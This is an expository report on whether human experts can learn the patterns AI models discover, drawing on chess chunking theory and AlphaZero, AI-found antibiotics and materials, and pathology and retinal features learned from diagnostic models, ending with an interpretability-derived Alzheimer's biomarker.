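Gobet and Simon later added templates to the theory. A template is a large pattern with some fixed pieces and some slots that a player fills in from the board. They built a program called CHREST that learns chunks and templates from masters' games. One of its templates has 13 fixed pieces, including white pawns on c4 and e4 and a black bishop on g7. It has slots for pieces whose positions vary, such as the white king and one of the rooks. Recognising the template lets a player take in 13 pieces at once, and filling each slot takes only a quarter of a second.

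Templates help explain how masters take in a position so quickly. A version of CHREST with 300,000 chunks recalled 84 per cent of the pieces in real positions after ten seconds, but only 64.5 per cent when the researchers switched off its template slots. Human masters averaged about 92 per cent. Gobet and Simon chose 300,000, six times the earlier estimate, to make the program's recall resemble a master's, so the number isn't independent evidence of how many chunks masters know.

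### How long would a new idea take to learn?

CHREST's learning times give a rough idea of the limit. The program takes eight seconds to form a new chunk and two seconds to add to an existing one, figures that come largely from earlier memory experiments. Working out a template takes at least several minutes.

Suppose that an engine's idea involves 1,000 chunks of four pieces each, all new to the student. Forming each chunk takes eight seconds, and adding the other three pieces takes two seconds each. Suppose also that the student needs ten new templates, at ten minutes (600 seconds) each. The total is

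1,000 × (8 + 3 × 2) + 10 × 600 = 20,000 seconds

or about five and a half hours. This assumes that the student studies only useful positions, never forgets anything and learns what to do with a pattern at the same time as the pattern itself. The 1,000 is a guess, equal to 2 per cent of Simon and Gilmartin's 50,000.

Real learning is much slower. At the same speed, a player could learn 50,000 four-piece chunks in under 200 hours, but Gobet and Simon note that reaching professional level takes nearly a decade. A player who trains for 1,000 hours a year for ten years and ends up with 50,000 chunks has spent an average of 12 minutes on each. With 300,000 chunks, the average is two minutes. At these rates, learning 1,000 new chunks would take between 33 and 200 hours, or one to five weeks of full-time study. These estimates may be too high, because players spend some of those ten years practising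 other skills.

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles had only four solved positions per concept. A position with 25 pieces holds about six four-piece chunks, so four positions contain about 24, plus any that appeared in the lines of play. If the concepts required hundreds of new chunks, the grandmasters had seen only a small fraction of them. Their scores still rose, perhaps because a grandmaster can build a new idea mostly from familiar chunks, or because they learned something simpler than the concepts.

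AlphaZero had vastly more experience, with the 44 million training games that Silver and colleagues report. If a person needed just one new chunk from each game, at eight seconds per chunk, the total would be

44,000,000 × 8 = 352,000,000 seconds

or about 98,000 hours. At 1,000 hours a year, that is 98 years.

A student doesn't need to repeat AlphaZero's training, which no person could do. The program started with random moves, so its first games contain little worth learning, and later games must repeat many of the same patterns. AlphaZero also changed its network only slightly after each batch of positions, whereas a person can learn a lot from one good example. The number of games AlphaZero needed to find its ideas is therefore a very poor guide to how long it would take to teach them.

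### When old knowledge gets in the way

Experts may also have trouble using a new idea because a familiar one comes to mind first. Scientific American describes an experiment in which strong chess players had to find the quickest checkmate. The position allowed a "smothered mate", a famous five-move sequence in which a knight checkmates a king hemmed in by its own pieces. It also allowed a less familiar checkmate in three moves. Once players had noticed the smothered mate, they seemed unable to find the shorter solution. But when the researchers moved one bishop so that the smothered mate no longer worked, players did find the three-move checkmate.

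In the Einstellung effect, the first idea a person has keeps them from finding a better one. *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) explains it using recordings of expert players' eye movements. The first idea drew the players' attention to information that supported it and away from information that didn't, even when they believed they were looking for alternatives.

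The effect has limits. When Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tested positions in which the familiar move was a blunder, all the experts avoided it and gradually shifted their attention elsewhere. Old knowledge may therefore be most harmful when it suggests a move that is good but not the best, as is often the case when a grandmaster's natural move differs from an engine's.

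Similarly, in the final test of Schut and colleagues' experiment, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their written comments but then chose another. The researchers suspect the players had learned the concept but fell back on strategies they knew better.

This can't be quite the same effect, because the players in the checkmate experiment never noticed the better solution, whereas the grandmasters did. In one puzzle, AlphaZero advances a pawn to a4 instead of winning back material. The grandmaster considered this move but rejected it because Black could protect the extra material by moving a rook to c5. AlphaZero judges that position differently. It treats the rook as badly placed on c5 and keeps pushing the pawn, which weakens Black's pawns.

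Schut and colleagues suggest that general rules influence such judgements. Beginners learn to control the centre, bring out their pieces and get the king to safety. AlphaZero learned no such rules from people, and in this puzzle it leaves its king in the centre. Seeing another good move may do little to weaken a player's habit. Showing the player exactly how the familiar move goes wrong might help more, since the experts in Sheridan and Reingold's study had no trouble giving up a familiar move that was a blunder.

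### Ideas that depend on long calculation

A strong player uses patterns to find promising moves and calculation to check them. Learning more patterns doesn't remove the need to check. To show why AlphaZero's pawn sacrifice next to its own king works, Schut and colleagues give a line in which White makes 12 moves, including a knight sacrifice. They conclude that concrete analysis overrides general rules here. A student could learn to consider the pawn sacrifice, but would still have to calculate whether it works in a given position.

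The work grows very quickly with depth. If a player considers three candidates at every move, for both sides, looking 12 moves ahead produces

3¹² = 531,441

different lines. At one line per second, checking them all would take about six days. A program that checked 60,000 a second, roughly the number of positions that AlphaZero examines, would need about nine seconds. If better pattern knowledge lets the player consider only two candidates each time, the number falls to 4,096, which takes just over an hour. Learning patterns therefore makes calculation much easier, but a person still can't do this much of it during a game.

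Some engine moves may be right only because hundreds of lines of play happen to work out well. These moves would have no short idea behind them to teach, just as some endgames may have no strategy simple enough to remember. Switching off AlphaZero's search would be a rough way to test for this. If the network still picks the move, it is possible to recognise the move without looking ahead, though the network may use far more patterns than a person can learn.

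People can learn to look further ahead, at least as beginners. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023), 30 people learned a game in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. The researchers fitted a computer model to each person's moves. The model scores a position by the patterns on the board, looks ahead along the most promising lines and sometimes overlooks a pattern. Its fitted settings give an estimate of how far each person looks ahead.

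Over five sessions, the players' ratings rose by about 90 points. Deeper planning added 36 points and fewer oversights added 46, while slightly worse quick judgements subtracted about 7, leaving about 15 points unexplained. The players planned about a quarter of a move further ahead with each session, or roughly one move further in total. The same trend appeared among 1,000 people who played a version of the game on their phones, though these players' quick judgements also improved.

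The model fitted people best with a planning depth of four to six moves, but it plans only the first few in detail. When van Opheusden and colleagues gave players more time per move, the players planned further ahead but didn't get better results. Judging by the model, they also overlooked more patterns, which cancelled out the benefit.

*Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) places the study by van Opheusden and colleagues in a long debate about whether expertise comes mostly from recognising patterns or from looking ahead. De Groot had found that chess masters examine about as many moves as weaker players, but better ones. The two findings are compatible, since de Groot compared people who already played chess, while van Opheusden and colleagues followed people learning a new and much simpler game. Neither study shows whether a grandmaster could learn to look much further ahead.

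### A ceiling or slow progress?

Chunking theory predicts that people learn chunks slowly and can hold only a limited number in mind at once, but that there is no fixed limit on how many they can store. Larger chunks and templates partly overcome the limit on what people can hold in mind.

Progress should get slower as a player improves, however. In the simulations that Gobet and Simon published in 1996, the share of pieces that the program recalled followed

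share = a + b × log N

where N is the number of chunks and a and b are constants. Each doubling of N therefore adds the same amount. Going from 500 chunks to 1,000 helps as much as going from 50,000 to 100,000, but at eight seconds per chunk the first takes 67 minutes and the second 111 hours. The formula describes a program's memory for positions, which isn't the same as playing strength, but it shows how an expert could seem to have reached a ceiling while still learning.

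Some evidence suggests that players have more room to improve than these estimates imply. Wei Ji Ma, who worked with van Opheusden, told Medical Xpress (2023) that even fairly modest practice can improve how deeply people plan. Go professionals had already trained for most of their lives, but they also kept improving for years once they had engines. The younger ones gained most, possibly because they had fewer old habits to overcome.

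Psychologists disagree about how much of the difference in skill between players comes from practice, but even a small share wouldn't prove a ceiling on what a player can learn. If everyone practised for the same number of hours, practice would explain none of the differences in skill, even if the players had learned everything by practising. Differences in ability may also affect how fast players learn more than how much they can eventually learn. A player who forms a chunk in six seconds instead of eight will learn a third more in the same time, but the slower player can still catch up by studying longer.

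Extra study helps much less with calculation. With three candidate moves to consider at each turn, looking one move further ahead triples the work, so a player who learned to calculate twice as fast would see only about 0.6 of a move further.

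## Can researchers recover the mechanism behind an AI prediction in drug and materials discovery?

Researchers have worked out the mechanism behind several AI predictions in chemistry, but mostly through ordinary laboratory work. A chess student can play on from an engine's move and see what happens, but a model that predicts which molecules kill bacteria usually gives only a score. The model was never trained to describe how those molecules act inside a cell.

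### Prediction, feature and mechanism

When a model correctly predicts that a molecule will stop a bacterium from growing, chemists can ask which features the model used, meaning the parts of the molecule that raised its score. They can also ask about the mechanism, which is how the molecule stops the growth, for example by blocking a particular protein.

The features a model uses don't necessarily reveal the mechanism, because a model can predict a result from features that only correlate with it. For example, every molecule in the training data that kills the bacterium might contain sulphur because they all belong to one family of drugs. A model could then score new members of the family correctly by detecting sulphur, even if the sulphur has no effect on the bacterium. The same can happen with features in medical images.

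Even when a feature matters, several mechanisms could explain why. A greasy side chain could help a molecule pass through the cell's membrane, tear the membrane apart or bind to a protein inside the cell. To find out which, researchers have to intervene, for example by altering the protein and checking whether the drug still works.

*Understanding the evolution of a de novo molecule generator* (2022) examines whether chemists could learn from a program that designs molecules, as Go players have learned from engines. Its method tracks which groups of atoms become more common as the program improves. Chemists could copy those groups but would still have to find out why the groups help.

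### Halicin

In *A deep learning approach to antibiotic discovery*, Stokes, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network on 2,335 molecules that they had tested on the bacterium *E. coli*. The network predicts from a molecule's structure how likely the molecule is to stop *E. coli* from growing. The researchers ran it on a library of 6,111 drugs and drug candidates, then tested the 99 highest-scoring molecules that were not in the training data. Of these, 51 stopped growth, compared with two of the 63 lowest-scoring molecules.

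They chose one of the 51, a possible diabetes treatment that they renamed halicin, partly because its structure was so unlike that of existing antibiotics. It killed many kinds of dangerous bacteria and cured infections in mice, but the network's score did not indicate how the drug worked.

Researchers often look for a drug's target by growing bacteria in its presence until some become resistant. If the survivors all have mutations in the gene for one protein, that protein is probably the target. But *E. coli* didn't become resistant to halicin in 30 days. This is a good property in a drug, but it left the researchers with no resistance mutations to trace.

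They measured gene activity instead and found that halicin quickly turned down the genes for movement. Earlier research had linked this response to a loss of the proton motive force, the energy that a bacterium stores across its membrane. This energy has two parts, a difference in acidity and an electrical voltage. Stokes and colleagues suspected that halicin removes the difference in acidity, and they tested this in several ways:

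- Halicin became less potent as they made the surroundings more alkaline, as they expected.
- They added a dye that gathers in the membrane and dims when the voltage rises. Cells that lose the difference in acidity raise their voltage to compensate, and halicin did dim the dye.
- Halicin weakened the antibiotic tetracycline, which needs the difference in acidity to enter the cell. It strengthened kanamycin, which relies mainly on the voltage.

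A drug that worked in some other way would be unlikely to pass all these tests. It is less certain how halicin removes the difference in acidity. Adding iron made it more potent, so it may bind to iron before it reaches the membrane. Researchers ran all these experiments and interpreted the results without AI.

Halicin's chemical features could have misled the researchers about how it works. Halicin has a nitro group, a nitrogen atom with two oxygens, attached to a ring of five atoms. *Deep learning and generative methods in cheminformatics and chemical biology* (2020) points out that the antibiotics nitrofurantoin and metronidazole do too. If the network gave halicin a high score because of this group, a chemist might have guessed that halicin works like nitrofurantoin. But when Stokes and colleagues deleted two genes whose loss can make *E. coli* resistant to nitrofurantoin, halicin was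 as potent as before.

### Abaucin

Liu, Catacutan and colleagues (2023) used the same approach against *Acinetobacter baumannii*, which causes infections in hospitals. They trained a network on about 7,500 molecules and applied it to 6,680 new ones. According to CIDRAP's *Artificial intelligence discovers new antibiotic candidate*, this gave them 240 molecules to test, of which nine worked. One of the nine, abaucin, kills *A. baumannii* but spares most other bacteria.

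This time the bacteria did become resistant. Their mutations lay just before the gene for a protein now called LolF, according to the review *Leveraging the lipoprotein trafficking pathway for the development of novel antimicrobials* (Gartrell, Trigler and colleagues, 2026). LolF belongs to the Lol system, which carries certain proteins from the bacterium's inner membrane to its outer membrane. The cell needs these proteins to build the outer membrane, and some are toxic if they build up in the wrong place. Measurements of gene activity also suggested that abaucin disrupts this transport.

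Mutations just before a gene can change how much of that gene's protein the cell makes. Such mutations here are good evidence that abaucin acts on the Lol system, but they don't show where it binds. That is still unknown because nobody has determined the structure of the *A. baumannii* version of the system. As with halicin, people worked out the mechanism without help from the network that found the drug.

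### Explaining the model's predictions

In *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning* (2024), Wong, Zheng and colleagues looked for molecules that would kill *Staphylococcus aureus* without harming human cells, and tried to find out which features their model was using. According to the review *Addressing antimicrobial resistance*, they measured how 39,312 compounds affected bacteria and human cells, then used neural networks to make predictions for another 12,076,365.

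To explain a molecule's high score, the researchers used Monte Carlo tree search, the method AlphaZero uses to look ahead. Each "move" removes a few atoms from the molecule, and the search looks for a small piece that still scores highly by itself. Molecules that share such a piece may belong to the same structural class.

The researchers tested 283 compounds and found that active ones were more common in the classes the search had identified. One class killed drug-resistant *S. aureus* and worked in infected mice. Chemists could therefore use the explanation to decide which part of the molecule to keep when making a better version.

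Identifying the atoms that produced the high score didn't tell the researchers what those atoms do to a bacterium. They investigated that in the laboratory, where the compounds appeared to disrupt the energy stored across the bacterium's membrane, much as halicin does.

### Enterololin

Researchers found the antibiotic enterololin without AI, then used AI to look for its mechanism. In *Discovery and artificial intelligence-guided mechanistic elucidation of a narrow-spectrum antibiotic*, Catacutan, Tran and colleagues (2025) tested 10,747 molecules in the laboratory on a strain of *E. coli* common in people with Crohn's disease. Enterololin was the only candidate left after they filtered the results.

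They then used DiffDock, a program that predicts how a small molecule will fit into a protein by repeatedly refining rough guesses about the molecule's position. According to Dillon (2025), in *Researchers discover new antibiotic for IBD*, DiffDock predicted in 100 seconds that enterololin binds to LolCDE, *E. coli*'s version of the transport complex that abaucin disrupts.

The researchers checked this by growing resistant *E. coli*, and most of the mutations were in two of the genes for LolCDE. MIT CSAIL's *AI maps how a new antibiotic targets gut bacteria* adds that they measured gene activity and used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to make cells produce less LolCDE. Both experiments also pointed to the transport system.

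Jon Stokes, who led the work, told Dillon that the investigation took six months and cost $60,000. He said it could have taken up to two years and cost about $2 million without AI. But this compares one project with a rough estimate for others. The resistant bacteria would also probably have led the researchers to the same genes without DiffDock, as they did for abaucin.

The researchers may also have suspected the Lol system was the target before running DiffDock. Gartrell and colleagues describe the docking as a test of that hypothesis. The original paper's abstract mentions clues from the molecule's structure as well as deep learning, and earlier laboratory screens had found other molecules that block LolCDE. If Stokes's team already suspected this target, DiffDock narrowed the search less than the two universities' accounts suggest.

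Docking programs can also be wrong. Wong, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking AlphaFold‐enabled molecular docking predictions for antibiotic discovery*, predicted how 218 antibacterial compounds would interact with 296 proteins that *E. coli* needs to live. They measured how the compounds affected 12 of these proteins. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect predictions score 1, docking averaged 0.48. Rescoring the results with machine learning raised this to 0.63 at best. DiffDock uses a different method and may well do better, but one correct prediction doesn't show how often it is right.

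The proposed binding site at least makes sense. DiffDock placed enterololin in LolE, one part of the complex. Szewczyk, Greene and colleagues (2026) found in *Liganded LolCDE structures reveal a common substrate-LolE interaction guiding bacterial lipoprotein transport* that several of the proteins the complex carries attach to the same groove in LolE. A drug bound there could plausibly block them, though an experimental structure showing enterololin in place would be much stronger evidence.

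| Antibiotic | What the model predicted | Molecules tested | Main evidence for the mechanism | AI's part in finding the mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halicin | It stops *E. coli* | 99, of which 51 worked | Gene activity, acidity and dye tests | None |
| Abaucin | It stops *A. baumannii* | 240, of which 9 worked | Resistant bacteria, gene activity | None |
| The 2024 class | It stops *S. aureus* and spares human cells | 283 | Tests of the membrane | Found the shared piece of the molecule, but not what it does |
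| Enterololin | It binds to LolCDE | 10,747, without AI | Resistant bacteria, gene activity, CRISPR | Proposed the target |

### Molecules that survive sunlight

In materials research, one group built the search for an explanation into the experiment. Angello, Friday and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-loop transfer enables artificial intelligence to yield chemical knowledge*, looked for light-absorbing molecules, of the kind that go into organic solar cells, that last longer in sunlight. They could make 2,200 different molecules from a set of standard building blocks. They didn't try them all, but ran a loop:

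1. An optimisation program proposes a batch of molecules. Some have high predicted scores, while others are unlike anything tested so far.
2. A robot makes the molecules, and the researchers substitute a similar one if a molecule proves too hard to make.
3. The researchers dissolve each molecule, shine artificial sunlight on it and measure how long it takes to lose a fifth of its ability to absorb light.
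4. They feed the results back into the program, which proposes the next batch.

A molecule's score was this lifetime multiplied by a measure of how much sunlight it absorbs. After five rounds and 30 molecules, less than 1.5 per cent of the total, the average score of the best five had risen by more than 500 per cent and then levelled off.

The program could find good molecules without anyone knowing why they were good. To look for a reason, the researchers calculated 114 physical and chemical properties of each molecule and fitted simple models that predicted a molecule's lifetime from a few of these properties. They tried every combination of two properties and many combinations of four. They tested each model by fitting it to all but one molecule and predicting that molecule's lifetime.

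The best single predictor of this kind of breakdown was the number of triplet states a molecule has at around 4.0 electronvolts. A triplet state is an excited state in which two electrons spin the same way, and it can last long enough to cause damage. Molecules with more triplet states near that energy broke down sooner. Chemists had usually looked for an explanation in the energy of a molecule's lowest triplet state, which is much lower.

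With thousands of models and only 30 molecules, some models will fit well by luck. To test their best model, the researchers used it to predict the lifetimes of all 2,200 molecules. They then made seven that it predicted would do well and seven that it predicted would do badly, choosing two groups that would absorb about the same amount of sunlight on average. The first group scored 165 on average and the second 97, a difference that chance would produce about 3 per cent of the time.

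This was a good test of the feature but not of any mechanism. Another feature, the number of atoms other than carbon and hydrogen, was about as common in the most accurate models. The researchers think it may have worked only because it picked out molecules containing one building block that breaks down quickly. If so, removing such atoms might not improve a molecule.

### From the feature to the solvent

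The high-energy triplet states were puzzling because a molecule rarely reaches them by absorbing light directly. Angello and colleagues noticed that their solvent, chlorobenzene, has a triplet state at 4.1 electronvolts. They proposed that the solvent was passing energy to the molecules, which then broke down.

To test this, they dissolved three molecules in other liquids. The scores rose by 90 to 150 per cent in toluene and by another 10 to 100 per cent in decane, whose triplet states, above 7 electronvolts, are too high to reach. Molecules with more triplet states around 4.0 electronvolts improved more, as they should if the explanation is right.

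The first improvement is weaker evidence for the mechanism than it looks. Toluene's lowest triplet state has about the same energy as chlorobenzene's, so toluene should also be able to pass on energy. But toluene is more chemically stable, which could explain why the molecules lasted longer in it. Moving from toluene to decane is a better test of the mechanism, and the gain from that change was sometimes only 10 per cent.

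The researchers also tried adding a substance that absorbs triplet energy. Dissolving it in the chlorobenzene improved the score by 20 per cent, but attaching it directly to their best molecule made the score 75 per cent worse. They suggest that energy passed through the attached substance back into the molecule, but they proposed this after seeing the result, so it still needs to be tested.

There is strong evidence that the solvent matters and moderate evidence for exactly how. The researchers worked only with solutions, to avoid the complications of solid films, so the same process may not limit the life of a finished solar cell.

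### A formula for crystals

Some researchers skip the complicated model and search directly for a formula that people can read. A well-known example involves perovskites, a family of crystals that includes promising materials for solar cells. Perovskites have the general chemical formula ABX₃, where A, B and X are charged atoms, but many compounds with this formula form a different kind of crystal.

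For decades, chemists predicted which ones would work using Goldschmidt's tolerance factor:

t = (r_A + r_X) / (√2 (r_B + r_X))

Each r is the radius of an atom, and a value near 1 means the atoms fit together well. In *New tolerance factor to predict the stability of perovskite oxides and halides* (2019), Bartel, Sutton and colleagues report that this rule was right for 74 per cent of 576 known compounds. They used a search method called SISSO to look for a better rule.

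The search starts with a few basic quantities, here mainly the atoms' radii and charges, and combines them using operations such as addition, division and logarithms. It then combines the results with one another, and the number of formulas explodes. With only four quantities and the four operations of arithmetic, one round produces 30 new formulas, a second about 2,800 and a third about 20 million, counting duplicates. Bartel and colleagues searched about three billion candidates. The method first keeps the formulas that best separate perovskites from other crystals, then looks for the best short combination among them. They ended up with

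τ = r_X/r_B − n_A (n_A − (r_A/r_B) / ln(r_A/r_B))

where n_A is the charge of atom A. If τ is below 4.18, the compound is probably a perovskite.

Caesium lead iodide shows how the two rules can disagree. Its radii are 1.88, 1.19 and 2.20 ångströms, and the charge of caesium is 1. The old formula gives 0.85, which is within the usual range for a perovskite. The new one gives

1.85 − 1 × (1 − 1.58/0.457) = 4.30

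which is above the limit. At room temperature, the compound does indeed settle into a different structure.

The new formula was right for 92 per cent of the 576 compounds. Its 91 per cent accuracy on 1,034 compounds outside the training set is more convincing, because a search through billions of formulas could easily find one that fits a few hundred compounds by chance.

Anyone with a calculator can use this formula, and part of it has a physical meaning. The ratio r_X/r_B has to be fairly small because B must be large enough for six X atoms to fit around it. The logarithm is harder to interpret, because the search kept it for helping to separate the two groups of crystals and nobody had derived it from the forces between atoms. A short formula like this is therefore still a predictive feature rather than a mechanism, though it is much easier to learn than anything inside a neural network.

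### Did the mechanism lead to anything new?

Angello and colleagues provide the best example of people using a mechanism to go beyond a model's suggestions. Their program could choose only between molecules, all dissolved in chlorobenzene, so it could not propose a different solvent. People thought of trying one only because they were trying to explain the role of the high-energy triplet states.

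Drugs that block the Lol system might one day help doctors treat infections that resist other drugs. Some *A. baumannii* resist important antibiotics by making an enzyme called OXA-23. Researchers looking for drugs that exploit this enzyme found fendiline, an existing drug, without using AI. They modified fendiline so that it would bond to any protein it touched, and it bonded to LolF. They also discovered that the Lol system carries OXA-23, so when a drug blocks the system, the enzyme ends up in the wrong place and poisons the cell. Gartrell and colleagues report that abaucin, too, became more potent against bacteria that make a lot of OXA-23. No model had suggested this weakness, and the network that found abaucin had learned only to predict whether bacteria grow.

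Knowing that enterololin targets LolCDE also changes which bacteria we should expect it to kill. Catacutan and colleagues describe the drug as specific to the family Enterobacteriaceae, but it is moderately active against *Serratia marcescens*, which Gartrell and colleagues place in a different family and which also makes LolCDE. They conclude that the drug's activity probably depends on the target rather than the family, although they can't yet explain why its potency varies so much. Potency also depends on how easily the drug gets through the outer membrane. Enterololin became hundreds of times more potent against the original strain when researchers added a substance that lets drugs through this membrane, an effect they could not have learned from a prediction of where the drug binds.

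Bartel and colleagues used the perovskite formula to rank more than 23,000 candidate compounds that nobody had made, even though the formula doesn't provide a full mechanism. That may be enough for a chemist who only wants to know what to try next. Drug developers need to understand more of the mechanism, because they have to choose a dose and make a molecule safer without losing whatever makes it work.

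AI-found antibiotics are still in preclinical development, and none has become a drug that helps patients, according to Nature's *AI is taking on antibiotic resistance* (2026). Models produce candidates much faster than people can explain how they work. In 2025, MIT researchers designed more than 36 million possible compounds but could get only 22 made, six of which killed bacteria. MIT's *Using generative AI, researchers design compounds that can kill drug-resistant bacteria* (2025) reports that the best candidates "appear to work" by disrupting membranes in new ways, which is a starting point for an explanation. By Stokes's estimates, fully investigating all six would cost about $360,000 if each investigation went as well as enterololin's, and up to $12 million if none did.

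## Can medical specialists be taught to see what a diagnostic model sees?

Medical specialists can learn to see at least some of what a model has found. Pathologists have learned to score a feature of colon cancer that a neural network had linked to survival. Eye doctors have learned to judge a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, though not very accurately. In both studies, as in the grandmasters' chess experiment, people studied what a model had found and then worked without it. But in the medical studies the right answers came from patients' records, so nobody could score well just by learning to agree with the model.

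### Tumour cells next to fat

After surgeons remove a colon tumour, a pathologist examines thin slices of it under a microscope to help predict how the disease will progress. At the intermediate stages, II and III, this prediction helps doctors decide who needs chemotherapy and for how long. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) developed a neural network using slides from 3,652 patients. They gave it the patients' survival records but didn't specify which features in the slides to use.

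They measured its accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is roughly the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a patient who died of the cancer within five years than to one who didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On two sets of new patients, the model scored 0.70 and 0.69.

To find out what the model was using, the researchers had a second network sort small patches of the slides into 200 groups by appearance, and checked which groups were associated with high risk scores. Standard information, such as the tumour's stage and grade, explained only 18 per cent of the variation in the scores, while the 200 groups explained 73 to 80 per cent. One group had an average risk score of 2.76, against 0.97 for the next highest. Its patches showed small clusters of abnormal tumour cells next to fat, a pattern the researchers called the tumour adipose feature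 (TAF).

Fat surrounds much of the bowel, so a tumour next to fat might simply have grown deep, which doctors already knew was a bad sign. But TAF still predicted survival when the researchers looked only at tumours in the same depth category.

Five people then judged whether each of 200 patches showed TAF, and they were right 87 to 95.5 per cent of the time. The two tissue pathologists did no better than the other three. But this was an easy test, because a pathologist normally has to find a feature on a whole slide.

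### Pathologists score the feature themselves

In *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues (2023) gave two pathologists the harder task of grading TAF on patients' tumour slides. The pathologists first discussed example patches, studied larger images that showed the feature in context and practised on archived cases. Each then used an ordinary microscope to examine all the tumour slides from 258 patients in Monza, Italy, without knowing the patients' outcomes. They graded TAF as absent, present in one place, present in several places or widespread.

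They gave the same grade in 72 per cent of cases, and agreed on whether TAF was widespread in 90 per cent. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, because most cases don't have widespread TAF. Researchers allow for this with a measure called kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The reported kappa of 0.69 implies chance agreement of about 68 per cent:

κ = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.69

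Pathologists agree much less about some markers they have used for years. L'Imperio and colleagues cite kappas of 0.23 to 0.28 for identifying cancer cells in small vessels on standard slides.

The pathologists' scores also predicted survival, but only when TAF was widespread. The table shows hazard ratios, which compare the rate of death in each group with the rate among patients without TAF, after allowing for stage. A ratio of 2 means twice the rate of death.

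| TAF | Death from any cause | Death from the cancer |
|---|---|---|
| In one place | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| In several places | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Widespread | 1.87 | 2.29 |

Within two years, 25 of the 63 patients with widespread TAF (40 per cent) had died, compared with 32 of the other 195 (16 per cent). The main planned test, which grouped TAF in several places with widespread TAF, gave a weaker result. The ratio was 1.55 for death from any cause and 1.86 for death from the cancer, but the latter was not statistically significant.

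Only 36 of the study's 123 deaths were recorded as deaths from the cancer. Patients with widespread TAF were also about twice as likely as the rest to die within two years with no record that the cancer was the cause. The researchers acknowledge that the records may have missed some cancer deaths, but widespread TAF could also be more common in people who were less healthy in general.

### Had pathologists already found it?

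Google researchers helped carry out this work, and Google's *Learning from deep learning* (2023) describes it as the first demonstration, to their knowledge, that medical experts can learn new prognostic features from machine learning. The experts did learn the feature from a machine, but pathologists in Germany had independently described a very similar marker, called SARIFA, in 2021. A tumour has this marker if at least one tumour gland, or a group of at least five tumour cells, directly touches fat at the tumour's advancing edge.

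*Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues, 2024) compared TAF with SARIFA. About two thirds of the 175 TAF patches checked from the original study also met the definition of SARIFA, and none of the 125 patches without TAF did. Among 138 patients without direct contact between tumour and fat, 45 had TAF, and their survival did not differ significantly from that of the other 93. The human definition may therefore be closer to what matters for survival, although a modest effect could easily be missed in a group this small.

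The human marker also has more evidence behind it. *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)* (Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues, 2026) combined seven groups of patients, 5,932 people in all, and found a hazard ratio of 1.77 for death from the cancer. All the studies used old cases, so the researchers still want a test that follows new patients.

People and a machine identified nearly the same feature separately, which is reassuring. It has also turned up in other models. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors*, by Krogue and colleagues, found a related pattern of fat and inflamed tissue when predicting whether the cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. But as of 2024, Reitsam and colleagues knew of no tissue marker first discovered by deep learning that pathologists used in routine practice.

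### Judging a patient's sex from the retina

Neural networks can tell whether a photograph of the back of the eye comes from a man or a woman, although eye doctors knew of no visible difference. The task has little practical use, but it is a good test of teaching because doctors start with no skill at it and the right answer is easy to check.

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) trained their own network and studied it with two kinds of picture. Heat maps showed that its decision depended mainly on the blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Other pictures showed how the network would change a photograph to make it look more male or more female. It added thick, vessel-like tubes to make an eye look male.

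Such pictures are easy to over-interpret, so the researchers treated them only as a source of ideas. They listed 14 specific differences and measured them in 100 new photographs. Nine seemed real, and five of those appeared again in another 400. Male eyes had longer blood vessels, more branches and more points where vessels meet or end. Vessels also covered more of one quarter of the retina, and the area around the optic disc was darker.

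These differences are small. Male eyes averaged 349 meeting and end points and female eyes 333, with a standard deviation of about 55 in each group. Given one male and one female eye, someone who counted the points perfectly and chose the eye with more as the male one would be right only about 58 per cent of the time.

The researchers then tested 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of such photographs. Each participant saw 100 pairs of photographs and chose the male eye in each. They then trained for about 15 minutes, first watching a short illustrated presentation and then working through 50 practice pairs with the answers. Afterward, everyone took the test again without feedback.

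| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 65.9% |
| Non-experts | 52.0% | 66.2% |

Neither group had done significantly better than guessing before the training, so the improvement very likely came from learning. The doctors' experience gave them no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with a study of sorting day-old chicks by sex, a job thought to need years of practice. Novices in that study matched professionals once someone had pointed out what to look for. People may not need expertise to learn a visual feature that someone can describe in a sentence, whereas Schut and colleagues suspected that only elite players could learn AlphaZero's ideas.

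What the participants learned is less clear. Even if the five differences were unrelated, I estimate that a perfect observer who combined them would be right about 65 per cent of the time. The real limit is probably lower because the differences are related: more branches usually mean more total length. Participants may also have picked up other cues from the practice pairs. A group that practised without the presentation would have shown how much people learned from the examples alone.

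### A possible blood marker for Alzheimer's disease

In January 2026, Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* described a marker found by studying a model's internals. Goodfire, which develops tools for interpreting AI models, examined Pleiades, Prima Mente's model of human DNA. Pleiades can detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. Earlier researchers had mostly studied methylation, the attachment of small chemical tags to DNA.

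Goodfire used a sparse autoencoder, the technique researchers had applied to chess networks, to split the model's activity into features. Nine features accounted for most of the model's success at detecting the disease, and all nine closely tracked the length of the DNA fragments.

The researchers then built a much simpler classifier that used only fragment lengths. They narrowed 2,478 candidate measurements to 11. They developed the classifier on 81 people, about half of them with Alzheimer's, and tested it on 25 people from a separate study. It reached an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.55 for a similar classifier that used only methylation.

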